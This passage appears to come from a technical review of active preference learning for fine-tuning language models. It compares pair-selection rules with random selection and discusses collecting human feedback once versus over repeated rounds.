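Double Thompson sampling worked very well for choosing ranking functions, but it did worse than random selection with language models. It found good responses, as intended, but comparing two good responses did little to improve the fine-tuned model. Rules designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality did much better, producing better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

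InfoMax, the rule that comes closest to choosing questions purely for information, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Its small advantage for the reward model was within the margin that *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats as noise. DeltaQwen, which assumes that the larger model's response is better instead of asking, had the best fine-tuning score. But its lead came mostly from one benchmark, and it did badly at training reward models and with two other fine-tuning algorithms.

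Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. The active rule first picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Models trained with this rule didn't reliably win more comparisons than those trained with random selection, and each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long.

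Active selection did help when training was unstable. In tests of harmlessness with a 2-billion-parameter model, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by about 10 or 12 points on average, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed the scores. The benefit was much smaller for the other models in those tests.

The null result is weaker evidence against Bayesian querying than it seems, because the rule that Oh and colleagues tested keeps no posterior. It measures how varied the language model's responses are, and they can vary even when the developer knows exactly which ones people prefer. Oh and colleagues explain the null result by saying that a modern model's own responses already make good training material when picked at random. If they are right, that would be a problem for a better rule too.

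Other recent papers report gains. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that standard criteria from experimental design don't suit preference data, and its rules needed fewer labels than existing methods. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past comparisons to direct exploration towards uncertain responses and also reports better use of data. The active approach can work, but how much it saves depends on the rule and on what the developer does with the answers.

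Programs supplied the answers in the four experiments with figures above. Asghari and colleagues' simulator draws its choices from a Bradley–Terry model, so the reward model's main assumption about choices holds exactly. Real annotators who change their minds or disagree with one another could reduce the savings.

### One round of feedback or many

Jeon and Van Roy's objection to collecting feedback first and deploying afterwards matters most when a system stays in use much longer than planned. In the earlier two-arm calculation, the right number of observations for a million rounds was about 535. If the system served a billion rounds instead, the expected loss would be about 620,000. Planning for a billion rounds would have meant collecting about 17,000 observations, with an expected loss of about 39,000.

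The argument for collecting feedback in batches is that annotators can work in parallel and developers retrain their models anyway, which extends exploration whenever they add new feedback. Feedback can also continue after release, as with OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users.

Even the active methods work in batches, of 64 comparisons for Asghari and colleagues and 200 for Cercola and colleagues. A batch can still avoid near-duplicates. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) update their uncertainty matrix after selecting each pair, before anyone has answered, so the next pair has to differ from those already in the batch. This is possible because the matrix depends on which pairs they select and not on the answers. In a Beta model, a + b can also be updated before the answer arrives, since it grows by one whichever answer the person gives.

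Unlike in the bandit models, training a language model changes the responses themselves, which gives developers another reason to go back to people for feedback. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on the original responses and still fail on those that the trained model produces, because training favors responses that the reward model overrates. If sixteen responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the response with the highest score will be overrated by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Even a large collection of old comparisons may include few such responses.

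How often to return depends on how much computation retraining takes. In Asghari and colleagues' periodic version, the developer retrains from scratch on all the data after every 25,600 choices. For 200,000 choices, this takes about eight rounds, and the reward model processes about 4.6 times as many batches as it would in a single round. Shorter periods improve the results but require more computation. Updating the existing models after each batch avoids this extra computation, but earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal.

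The evidence for collecting feedback repeatedly is stronger than the evidence for choosing each question by its information gain. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it first on fresh comparisons of the current model's responses, and adopt a more sophisticated rule for choosing pairs only if it outperforms random selection.
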